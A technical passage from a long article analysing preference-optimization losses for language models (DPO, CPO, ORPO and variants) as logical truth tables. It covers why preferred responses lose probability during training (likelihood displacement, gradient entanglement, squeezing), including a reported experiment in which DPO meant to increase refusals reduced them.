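This cannot be the whole explanation, because the run that scored 93.6 percent already took the logarithm of each truth degree. Its loss for each pair was log a − log c whenever a exceeded c, which is the same form as RRHF's loss. Badreddine and colleagues improved on earlier fuzzy losses by computing everything in log space, but they built the implication from "not a, or c" with a smoothed maximum, so their results do not test the ratio.

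A similarity in size between w and l could contribute, but it can't be the main reason either. When a exceeds c, a share a/(a + c) of the product R-implication's gradient with respect to the truth degrees goes to the consequent. That share is 99 percent for a = 0.1 and c = 0.001, and 51 percent for two length-normalized responses with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.37. This fits the MNIST measurements, but a language model's gradient acts through log w and log l, and RRHF's gradient with respect to these is equally large for both responses, however far apart their probabilities are.

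Similar scales probably matter more for what the comparison means. A classifier that assigns 0.1 to "raven" and 0.001 to "black" may be correct to give both low probabilities, so the ratio of 100 is not evidence of a mistake. Two length-normalized probabilities measure the same kind of thing, so comparing them makes sense.

The preference label is probably the most important difference. On MNIST, the rules applied to every pair of images, including the great majority where the antecedent and the consequent were both false. Raising the consequent for those pairs trained the network toward a false conclusion. In preference data, someone has judged which of the two responses is better. If l exceeds w, the model's ranking contradicts that label, and raising w and lowering l both reduce the error. Applying the product R-implication only to MNIST pairs that show the same digit would test this explanation.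 If it is right, most of the damage should disappear.

### From image classifiers to language models

The gradient formulas are the same for images and text, so the classifier experiments are relevant to preference losses. They show that a network can satisfy a constraint vacuously even when a better solution is available, and that averaging over many barely relevant cases makes this more likely. They also show that the weight of the logic term and how cases are combined can matter more than the choice of implication.

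The rankings of the logics are much less likely to carry over, since they already change from one MNIST task to another. A digit classifier has only ten possible answers, so if training lowers the probability of "zero", that probability has to go to the other nine, and the labelled images help determine which. Lowering the probability of a language model's bad answer about brake fluid can raise the probability of any other text the model could write, and the preference pair provides no information about nearly all of that text.

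The values are also on a different scale. For a classifier, the product S-implication still gives the antecedent a substantial gradient when both statements have values near zero. For whole responses without length normalization, the same formula gives almost no gradient, so the imbalance measured on MNIST would hardly affect training. With normalization the imbalance returns, but its size depends on w, not on how common ravens are.

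In the image experiments, van Krieken and colleagues also knew which digit each image showed, so they could tell whether a push on an antecedent was correct. A preference pair doesn't include a correct answer for either response alone, so accuracy on the pairs doesn't show whether a model learned to accept the better response or only to reject the worse one. To find out, we have to track the two responses' probabilities separately.

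## Which losses reward making both responses unlikely: predictions and a small test

The truth tables suggest what will happen to those two probabilities. The most important row is the both-false state, in which the model treats neither response as valid. When training makes both responses less likely, weight moves into that row, and the effect on the loss depends on how the loss counts that row.

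### How each loss treats the both-false state

Seven losses are enough to show the range. Four were described in detail earlier: CPO, ORPO, unCPO (the plain rule l → w without constraints) and CEUnl (cross-entropy with an unlikelihood term). The other three, cCPO, cfUNL and qfUNL, come from the grid of sixteen. cCPO differs from CPO only when the model accepts both responses, which cCPO counts only in the model's favour. cfUNL is unCPO without the row where both responses are accepted. qfUNL also leaves out that row, but counts the both-false row on both sides.

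The last two columns give each loss (with β = 1) for a pair in the wrong order, before and after both probabilities shrink by a factor of ten.

| Loss | Top | Bottom | Both-false row | w = 0.2, l = 0.4 | w = 0.02, l = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unCPO | 1 − l + lw | l(1 − w) | for | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| cfUNL | 1 − l | l(1 − w) | for | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| qfUNL | 1 − l | 1 − w | both | 0.85 | 0.70 |
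| ORPO | w(1 − l) | l(1 − w) | left out | 1.30 | 1.11 |
| CPO | w | l | left out | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| cCPO | w | l(1 − w) | left out | 0.96 | 1.09 |
| CEUnl | w(1 − l) | 1 − w(1 − l) | against | 2.12 | 3.95 |

unCPO and cfUNL reward the both-false state. Shrinking both probabilities takes these losses almost to zero, although the dispreferred response is still twice as probable as the preferred one. CEUnl penalizes the state, and its loss nearly doubles.

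CPO, ORPO and cCPO leave out the state where the model accepts neither response, and DPO's sixteen-row table omits every row where the trained model accepts neither. This conditioning constraint removes the reward for rejecting both responses but doesn't penalize or prevent it. In the example, the weight of the both-false row grows from 0.48 to 0.94, and the CPO loss stays at exactly 1.10 because w/l has not changed.

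qfUNL is an odd case. As both probabilities approach zero, its fraction approaches 1 and its loss approaches 0.69, whichever response is ahead. Shrinking both therefore helps when the pair is in the wrong order and hurts when it is in the right order.

### Which losses push both probabilities down together

The table compares two points, but gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. Adding a loss's derivatives with respect to log w and log l gives the rate at which the loss changes when both log-probabilities rise by the same amount. If this sum is positive, lowering both equally reduces the loss. A descent step therefore lowers log w + log l when the sum is positive and raises it when the sum is negative.

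| Loss | Derivative by log w | Derivative by log l | Sum | Sum if w = 0.4, l = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unCPO | −0.12 | +0.47 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| cfUNL | −0.09 | +0.58 | +0.49 | +0.08 |
| qfUNL | −0.14 | +0.38 | +0.24 | −0.18 |
| ORPO | −0.91 | +1.21 | +0.30 | −0.11 |
| CPO | −0.67 | +0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| cCPO | −0.77 | +0.62 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| CEUnl | −1.00 | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

The first three columns of numbers use w = 0.2 and l = 0.4, and the last swaps the two values so that the pair is in the right order. The sum is always zero for CPO and DPO, and always negative for cCPO. For ORPO and qfUNL it is positive when l is larger than w and negative when w is larger. The unCPO sum is positive whenever w is below one half, and the cfUNL sum is positive over a slightly wider range. The CEUnl sum is negative only when l is below one half. Above that, the push against the dispreferred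 response is strong enough to lower the total, even though the loss penalizes the both-false state. Changing β multiplies both of a loss's derivatives by the same positive number, so none of these signs change.

ORPO, CPO and cCPO treat the both-false state identically, but their sums differ because of the both-true row. The next grid gives the sum for all sixteen losses between CEUnl and unCPO, again at w = 0.2 and l = 0.4.

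| Both-false row | Both-true row: against | Left out | Both | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | CEUnl −0.33 | l3 −0.51 | sCE −0.85 | CE −1.00 |
| Left out | cUNL +0.51 | ORPO +0.30 | CPO 0 | cCPO −0.15 |
| Both | l20 +0.37 | qfUNL +0.24 | l5 +0.17 | bCE +0.06 |
| For | fUNL +0.67 | cfUNL +0.49 | l14 +0.50 | unCPO +0.35 |

At this point, the four losses that count the both-false row only against the model have negative sums, and the eight that count it in favour, whether or not they also count it against, have positive sums. If a loss leaves that row out, the sign depends on the both-true row, so losses that penalize accepting both answers push the pair down, while cCPO, which rewards accepting both, pushes the pair up.

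If the two log-probabilities could move freely, with each responding only to its own derivative, the predictions would be these:

- Under unCPO and cfUNL, the dispreferred response falls a long way and the preferred one barely rises, so their average log-probability falls.
- Under CPO and DPO, one rises as much as the other falls, and the average stays where it is.
- Under cCPO, the average rises.
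- Under ORPO and qfUNL, the average falls for pairs in the wrong order and rises for pairs in the right order.

None of these losses is predicted to make the preferred response less likely. Every derivative with respect to log w in the table is negative, so raising the preferred response's probability lowers all seven losses. That probability can fall only if it is linked to the probability of the other response, as it is in a language model through shared parameters.

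A rough calculation shows how strong the tie must be for the preferred response to fall. Suppose the gradients of log w and log l with respect to the model's parameters have equal length, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, so that c = 1 means they point the same way. A small step then changes log w in proportion to the upward push on the preferred response minus c times the downward push on the dispreferred one. With the pushes in the table, the preferred response falls once c exceeds 0.15 under cfUNL, 0.25 under unCPO, 0.38 under qfUNL and 0.75 under ORPO. Under CPO, cCPO and CEUnl it can't fall in this simple setting, because c would have to be greater than 1.

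For unCPO, the threshold is w/(1 − w), so it drops as the preferred response becomes less likely. Once that response's probability starts to fall, a smaller overlap is enough to keep it falling. The two answers about brake fluid share a prompt and much of their wording, so a substantial overlap would not be surprising.

### The test on Qwen-0.5B

Richardson and colleagues trained Qwen-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, with CPO, cCPO, qfUNL, cfUNL and unCPO. They started from a version already tuned on about 6,000 examples to follow instructions. The preference data was UltraFeedback, about 60,000 pairs assembled from several sources. They held out about 1,300 examples to choose settings and used a separate test set of 2,000 for the final comparison.

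They set β to 1 and normalized for length, so the derivatives above apply directly to their losses. The cross-entropy term they added was −λ log w.

One set of runs in the preprint fixed the learning rate and trained for three epochs with λ at 0.01, settings chosen to bring out the more extreme behaviour of each loss. The runs tracked the log-probabilities of both responses. unCPO and cfUNL drove both responses towards zero probability, on the training data and on the evaluation data. Another loss kept both probabilities high. The preprint calls this loss cfUNL too, but the same loss can't both drive the probabilities towards zero and keep them high. The correct name is almost certainly cCPO, because its truth table gives credit for accepting both responses and cfUNL's doesn't.

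These curves fit the predictions fairly well. Of the losses tested, the two with the largest positive sums lowered the probabilities of both responses, and the one with a negative sum kept both up. The preferred response's probability fell more than it would if the two could move independently, which indicates that they are tied together strongly enough for the thresholds above to matter. Richardson and colleagues did not measure the overlap itself.

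The fall is more striking because the cross-entropy term penalizes the both-false state. At λ = 0.01, though, that term is weak at first. It adds 0.01 to the upward push on the preferred response, while unCPO's downward push on the dispreferred one is 0.47 in the example. The unCPO push shrinks with l but the cross-entropy push does not, so the two become equal when l reaches about 0.01, and the loss then no longer favours a joint fall.

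### Win rates against CPO

A model that assigns low probability to both responses in a pair may still write good answers, because it may have moved the probability to better ones. To compare the models' own answers, Richardson and colleagues had each model respond to the test prompts and scored the responses with a separate reward model of 1.8 billion parameters. A loss's win rate is the percentage of prompts on which its model scored at least as high as the model trained with CPO. The columns after the first give the win rates on five parts of UltraFeedback.

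| Loss | Overall | Evol | False-QA | Flan | ShareGPT | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cCPO | 52.0 ± 0.6 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
| qfUNL | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 45.3 | 34.7 | 57.9 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| cfUNL | 46.1 ± 0.4 | 46.1 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 44.1 |
| unCPO | 46.0 ± 0.2 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 44.8 |

Based on the curves, Richardson and colleagues expected unCPO and cfUNL to do worst, and both did. They suggest that the established losses may succeed because they are neither too strict nor too loose.

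The results suggest that which outcome a loss permits matters more than how strict the loss is overall. cCPO and unCPO are both looser than CPO by the entailment test, but cCPO did at least about as well as CPO, while unCPO did worse. The two differ in the both-false row, which unCPO counts in the model's favour and cCPO leaves out.

unCPO and cfUNL support this from the other direction. They treat the both-false row alike and differ only in the both-true row, and their win rates are within 0.7 points of each other on every part of the data. That is what we would expect if both models ended up with low probabilities for both responses, because the both-true row has weight lw and then hardly contributes.

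All of this rests on differences of a few points, and there are several reasons to be careful with them.

Richardson and colleagues counted ties as wins, because some prompts call for a single-token answer such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Two equally good models would therefore score above 50. If 4 percent of the prompts were ties and the two models split the rest evenly, the win rate would be 52.0, which is cCPO's score. So the test doesn't show that cCPO is better than CPO, and Richardson and colleagues call it only competitive. Counting ties as wins also raises the scores of unCPO and cfUNL, so their true disadvantage is larger than the table suggests.

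**Noise.** The ± figures come from generating the responses three times with different random seeds. They don't include the variation from retraining the model, which could easily be larger. The choice of 2,000 prompts also gives a single run a standard error of about 1.1 points. The gap between cCPO and unCPO is large compared with that error, but qfUNL's shortfall against CPO is not.

The same small reward model was used to choose the settings for each loss and to score the final models, so any bias in that model would have affected both steps. Nobody checked whether people would agree with its scores.

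The models in the win-rate table may not be the ones behind the log-probability curves. For the table, Richardson and colleagues searched over learning rates, numbers of epochs, batch sizes and values of λ from 0 to 1, and picked the best model for each loss. The two values of λ that worked best, 0.01 and 0.1, affect unCPO differently. For two responses with normalized probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.38, the sum of unCPO's derivatives is 0.13, and a λ of 0.1 reduces it to 0.03. If the selected unCPO model used a λ of 0.1, the probabilities of both responses may have fallen much less than the curves show, in which case the model's low win rate would need another explanation.

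One possible explanation is that unCPO and cfUNL teach the model little about the preferred response. In the example, they push its probability up with strengths of 0.12 and 0.09, compared with 0.67 for CPO. A model trained this way could write worse answers even if the probability of the preferred response never fell. Tracking w in the selected models and comparing it with the win rates would help distinguish the two explanations.

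The breakdown by data source is harder to interpret. qfUNL beat CPO on Flan, a collection of language tasks that often have short answers, and lost badly on False-QA, a set of questions with false premises. Richardson and colleagues conjecture that different kinds of preference data call for different rules. That may be right, but the False-QA figure has an uncertainty of 6.3 points, and single-token answers, and therefore ties, are most likely on Flan. Ties alone can't explain the Flan result, since unCPO and cfUNL stayed near 46 on the same prompts, unless their answers matched CPO's less often.

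The choice of losses also limits the conclusions. None of the four new losses penalizes the both-false state, so the test compares rewarding that state with ignoring it and provides little evidence about penalizing it, except through the added cross-entropy term. Including CEUnl would have filled that gap. Richardson and colleagues describe the experiments as small and meant to suggest uses for the framework, and no one seems to have repeated them with a larger model or other data.

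DPO, the loss that developers use most, was not in the comparison either. Its derivatives add up to zero, so on this analysis it doesn't favor raising both responses over lowering both, or the reverse. Their probabilities can still change. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO can be derived from a different problem than the usual one. The standard derivation penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model on any response it could write, while this one applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. The paper proves that in the best solution to this second problem, the preferred and dispreferred responses both tend to become less likely.

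## Falling probability of preferred responses in language model fine-tuning

That proof concerns the best solution to a training problem, and real training usually stops well short of it. By 2024, though, several groups had noticed that the preferred response often becomes less likely during DPO while the margin keeps growing. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses are lower at the end of training than at the start.

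When both responses lose probability, some other text must gain it. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if that text is about as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

### One prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed the fall in preferred responses' probability to limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training examples or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues used a setup that removed most of these factors. Each prompt asks the model whether it would make a given statement, and the answer is a single token. After a short supervised stage on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one of them. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, with different prompts, and kept only the runs in which the loss never rose.

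The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column lists notable tokens that gained probability and differ in meaning from the preferred one.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest drop | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
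| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to output "No" rather than "Never" can therefore make it output "Yes". This reversal happened only when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings. When the model was trained to output "Yes" rather than "No", the probability went to variants of "Yes", such as the lowercase form or the word with a leading space.

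The drops look less severe if we compare the start of training with the end, as the definition does. In four of the six settings, the preferred token's probability was 0.18 to 0.86 higher after 100 steps than before training, so it had risen, dropped and in some cases recovered. The swing to the opposite meaning could also be brief. In the OLMo runs that preferred "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability after 5 steps, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90, so stopping at step 5 would have produced a very different model.

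Models trained without the supervised stage also showed large drops in the probability of preferred responses, so that stage is not the cause. Among these models, though, only Gemma-2B shifted probability to responses with the opposite meaning.

### Why a third token gains

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token pair, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. Every other token's score changes according to how well its unembedding aligns with that direction.

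A made-up example with two-dimensional unembeddings shows the effect. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), where the first coordinate roughly measures negativity. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which points away from negativity because "Never" is the more negative word. Its inner products with the three unembeddings are −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes".

Suppose "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the hidden embedding moves a tenth of a unit along this direction. The probabilities become 0.56, 0.15 and 0.28. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen, so the DPO loss is lower, but both tokens have lost probability to "Yes".

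Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in them. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and a component of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Moving the hidden state along this difference raises the logit of "No" only slightly, and can raise the logits of unrelated tokens much more.

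They also proved that the preferred token's probability cannot fall in this setting if the hidden embedding is frozen and only the unembeddings are trained. The log-probability then rises at a rate proportional to 1 − w + l, which is never negative. The drop therefore depends on training the layers that produce the hidden embedding.

### Overlap between the two responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

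CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and should mean a larger fall. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. It also sets a large number of coefficients to 1, although only about 69 percent of them were positive when Razin and colleagues measured them.

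The CHES score worked well despite these shortcuts. Pairs from UltraFeedback were sorted by score, and a separate model was trained with DPO on each of five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The preferred responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, though it rose in the lowest group. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the two responses and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the fall.

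Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar condition from the gradients. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

- C(‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩) for the preferred response
- C(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²) for the dispreferred response

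where C is a positive number that depends on the step size, β and the current margin. They call this gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient. The margin changes by C‖g_w − g_l‖², so it never shrinks, but the individual probabilities can go either way.

The rough calculation in the previous section used gradients of equal length, and with equal lengths DPO cannot lower the preferred response's probability. Now suppose that g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The inner product is 1.2, so the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses change by −0.2C and −2.8C, and both responses become less likely. If we swap the lengths, the changes are +2.8C and +0.2C, and both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues observed that the dispreferred response often has the longer gradient, which would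 explain why the preferred response's probability commonly falls.

CHES has the same form as their condition, since both compare an inner product with a squared norm on the preferred side. Razin and colleagues noticed that in high-scoring UltraFeedback pairs, the dispreferred response was often the longer one. This form makes sense of that pattern, because a longer response sums more terms, so its side of the comparison tends to be larger.

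Yuan and colleagues compared losses by training Mistral 7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred response. CPO, RRHF and other losses with an added term for the preferred response raised its log-probability.

They then looked for the source of the overlap by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. With "Positive" as the preferred response and "Negative" as the dispreferred one, the preferred response became more likely. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the preferred one became less likely, and its probability fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were sometimes almost identical.

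One explanation is that DPO raises the probability of the shared words in the preferred response and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the model already predicts those words better after the preferred opening, the downward effect is slightly stronger, so the words become less likely in the preferred response too. Over a long shared ending, these small losses can add up to more than the gain on the one word that differs.

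This seems to conflict with the finding that edit distance does not predict the fall, probably because the datasets differ. The sentiment responses differ in one word, whereas two UltraFeedback answers usually differ throughout, so edit distance is a poor measure of how similarly the model represents them.

### The squeezing effect

Overlap can lower the probability of the preferred response at any point in training. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a different mechanism, a result of the softmax called the squeezing effect, to explain why running DPO for too long makes even desired responses less likely.

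At one position in the dispreferred response, the model might have four possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. One gradient step on the four scores, with step size 1, lowers the log-probability of one of these tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After pushing D down | 0.89 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
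| After pushing A down | 0.74 | 0.198 | 0.047 | 0.011 |

Pushing down a token raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. Pushing down D raises A's score by 0.8 and B's by only 0.15, so probability moves to A from B and C as well as from D. Pushing down A raises the probability of all three other tokens. The damage therefore comes from pushing down a token that was already unlikely.

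In DPO, this situation arises late in training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the dispreferred response becomes less likely as training goes on, so the squeezing gets stronger. The situation can also arise early if the dispreferred response is one the model would hardly ever write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, traces the effect to these "easy negatives". The loss on such a pair is small, but the gradient from the dispreferred response can be disproportionately large.

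The squeezing effect cannot explain the one-token experiment. When two tokens compete at the same position, the softmax terms in their gradients are identical and cancel, so the update raises one token's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. After the responses diverge, the softmax terms no longer cancel because the later tokens in each response follow different text. Squeezing at positions in the dispreferred response then affects the preferred response through their shared parameters.

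A formula from Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to study models that refuse too often, separates these influences. For a small training step, the change in a response's log-probability is roughly the product of three factors:

- the softmax at the response being observed
- the overlap between the parameters that affect it and those that affect the training example
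- the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores on the training example

The choice of loss enters directly only through the third factor.

More recent measurements show the same fall. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked 500 training examples while models learned preferences between pieces of code. Supervised training steadily raised the preferred code's log-probability, and DPO gradually lowered it, even when the supervised stage came first. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still treats displacement as a critical problem for this family of methods, and includes experiments on Qwen3 and Gemma-3. But the most detailed measurements come from models released in 2024 or earlier.

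*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the push against dispreferred responses may also help DPO generalize better than supervised training. The paper separates this push from the one towards preferred responses and finds that, later in training, the push against dispreferred responses shapes how the model behaves on unfamiliar data.

### Is the fall inevitable?

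*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO must lower the probability of the preferred response. The average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the reference model equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference model and the trained model, so it is never positive. A typical response from the reference model must therefore become less likely whenever the two models differ.

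This is correct for typical responses, but a preferred response has won a comparison and may not be typical. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the argument shows that their average log-probability over all such pairs must fall. The preferred response's log-probability can still rise if the dispreferred response's falls by more. The argument doesn't apply to pairs written by people or other models. The preferred response's probability did rise in the lowest CHES group and in the sentiment runs with one-word answers.

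The argument corrects one of the earlier predictions. If the two log-probabilities could move freely, DPO would leave their average unchanged. But the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so the average has to fall for fresh pairs sampled from the reference model.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement can make a model less safe. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour. The researchers used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, and treated refusals as preferred. When both responses had the same label, they used a reward model to choose between them.

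After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", DPO pushed the model along the difference between two similar answers, and probability shifted to text that complied with the request. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also lowered the refusal rate, so pairs of refusals were not the only cause.

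The researchers tried three remedies: adding a cross-entropy term, using human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant response, and keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the preferred response's log-probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
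| DPO with a cross-entropy term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |

In the last row, filtering raised the refusal rate more than the cross-entropy term did, even though the preferred refusals became much less likely. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

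A model can refuse a harmful request in thousands of ways, so if one refusal loses probability to others, the user sees no difference. If the probability moves instead to instructions for carrying out the request, the model has become unsafe. The log-probability of the original refusal is much the same in both cases.

The same reasoning applies to other tasks. A fall may even help if probability moves to a correct answer from a preferred response that was only the better of two bad ones, like the brake-fluid answer that warns of danger but still denies that the fluid will kill you. Yuan and colleagues are more worried about cases where the preferred response is close to ideal, such as a human solution to a maths problem or an answer from a much stronger model, because most alternatives are worse. They also warn that the probabilities of both responses can rise, making an unsafe dispreferred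 response more likely than before.

Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has succeeded there. Their refusal experiment used small models and the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, so it shows that catastrophic displacement can happen, but not how often it does.

### Ranking the two responses correctly

Even when the preferred response keeps its probability, the model may assign a higher probability to the dispreferred one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response is at least as probable as the other. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60 percent on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr,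 scored 53 or 54 percent with length normalization and 40 to 42 percent without it. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their unnormalized probabilities.

These models are old, but the explanation does not depend on their age. DPO rewards a change from the reference model, which often gives the dispreferred response the higher probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response is 20 higher than for the preferred one. The loss on that pair starts at 0.69 and has to drop below 0.13 before the preferred response becomes more likely. If the gap is 50, the loss has to drop below 0.007.

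Training usually stops long before that. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that began in the wrong order by the time validation loss reached its minimum. It mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

A better ranking does not guarantee better answers either. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the model's win rate (how often a judge preferred its answers) rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

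In their 2026 statistical theory of DPO, Wills and colleagues define contextual preference accuracy as the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, with half credit for no change. They prove that a low loss guarantees accuracy within √(2E) of the best possible value, where E is the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum. If E is 0.005, for example, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points.

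Part of E may come from the mismatch with the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, and a larger model cannot remove that part. To measure the mismatch, Wills and colleagues add up the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which should total zero under Bradley-Terry. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with log-odds of 1, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The average square of this total is called the triangle-curl. Under some additional assumptions, E is at least a fixed multiple of the triangle-curl.

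None of this constrains the two probabilities separately. As Wills and colleagues note, both responses may become less likely even when the ratio of their probabilities shifts in favor of the preferred response. A model could have perfect contextual preference accuracy while every preferred response in the dataset became less likely.

### What the logic explains

The same conclusion follows from the truth table in the logical account. DPO ignores the both-false state, so its loss stays the same when the probabilities of both responses fall without changing the margin, and decreases when the fall widens the margin. This explains why DPO permits displacement, but not when displacement will happen, how large it will be or which text will gain probability.

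The logical structure of a preference loss doesn't determine whether preferred responses become more or less probable. In the experiments, the same loss raised their probability in the group with the lowest CHES scores and lowered it in the group with the highest. IPO has the same preference structure as DPO, but its largest one-token drops were smaller in five of the six settings, partly because Razin and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower for IPO. The truth table for the pair "No" and "Never" also doesn't include "Yes" as a statement, so it can't be used to predict how the probability of "Yes" will change.

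A loss that rewards the both-false state can cause displacement as well as permit it, even when the hidden embeddings stay fixed. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses are single tokens with probability 0.1 each, a third token has probability 0.8, and only the unembeddings are trained. Under DPO, the preferred token's probability must rise, as the proof by Razin and colleagues shows. Under unCPO, the plain rule l → w, the push against the dispreferred token is nine times as strong as the push for the preferred one. The softmax passes part of that push on to the third token, and the preferred token's probability falls.

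To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to vary the loss and the overlap together. Razin and colleagues varied the overlap but used only DPO and IPO, while Richardson and colleagues varied the loss on a single dataset. Training CPO, cCPO and unCPO on both low-CHES and high-CHES pairs would combine the two designs:

- If the preferred response falls for high-CHES pairs under all three losses and rises for low-CHES pairs under all three, overlap is the main cause.
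- If it falls under unCPO and rises under cCPO in both groups, the treatment of the truth table's rows matters more.
- If CPO behaves like cCPO on low-CHES pairs and like unCPO on high-CHES pairs, the loss and the overlap work together, which is what the gradient formulas suggest.

Timing would help distinguish overlap from squeezing. Overlap can lower the preferred response's probability from the first training step, whereas squeezing should begin only once the dispreferred response is unlikely. Squeezing should also be weaker when the model itself generated the dispreferred response. Researchers would also have to sample from the model during training and record which answers gain probability, because the log-probabilities of the two responses cannot show whether probability lost by a refusal has moved to another refusal or to compliance.

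## Changes to the loss that keep preferred responses likely

Researchers have tried to stop preferred responses from losing probability by changing which outcomes the loss rewards, by weakening the push against the dispreferred response, and by changing the training data. The logical account can describe only the first of these changes, because a truth table only records which outcomes count for or against the model.

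### Adding a cross-entropy term

The simplest fix adds −λ log w to the preference loss, where λ is the new term's weight. The published CPO and ORPO losses already include this cross-entropy term, and Richardson and colleagues give its weight in ORPO as 1. On its own, the term is the semantic loss of w, so it penalizes the model in every row where w is false. For CPO and ORPO, it newly penalizes only the row where both responses are false, because the preference loss already penalizes the row where the model accepts only the dispreferred response. DPO leaves out every case where the trained model accepts neither response and some where it accepts only the dispreferred one, and the new term penalizes all of these.

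When β and λ are both 1, adding the two losses multiplies the probabilities inside their logarithms, which is how product logic computes "and". The model then has to satisfy the preference rule and treat the preferred response as valid. A single preference structure can't express both requirements together, because the combined expression contains w².

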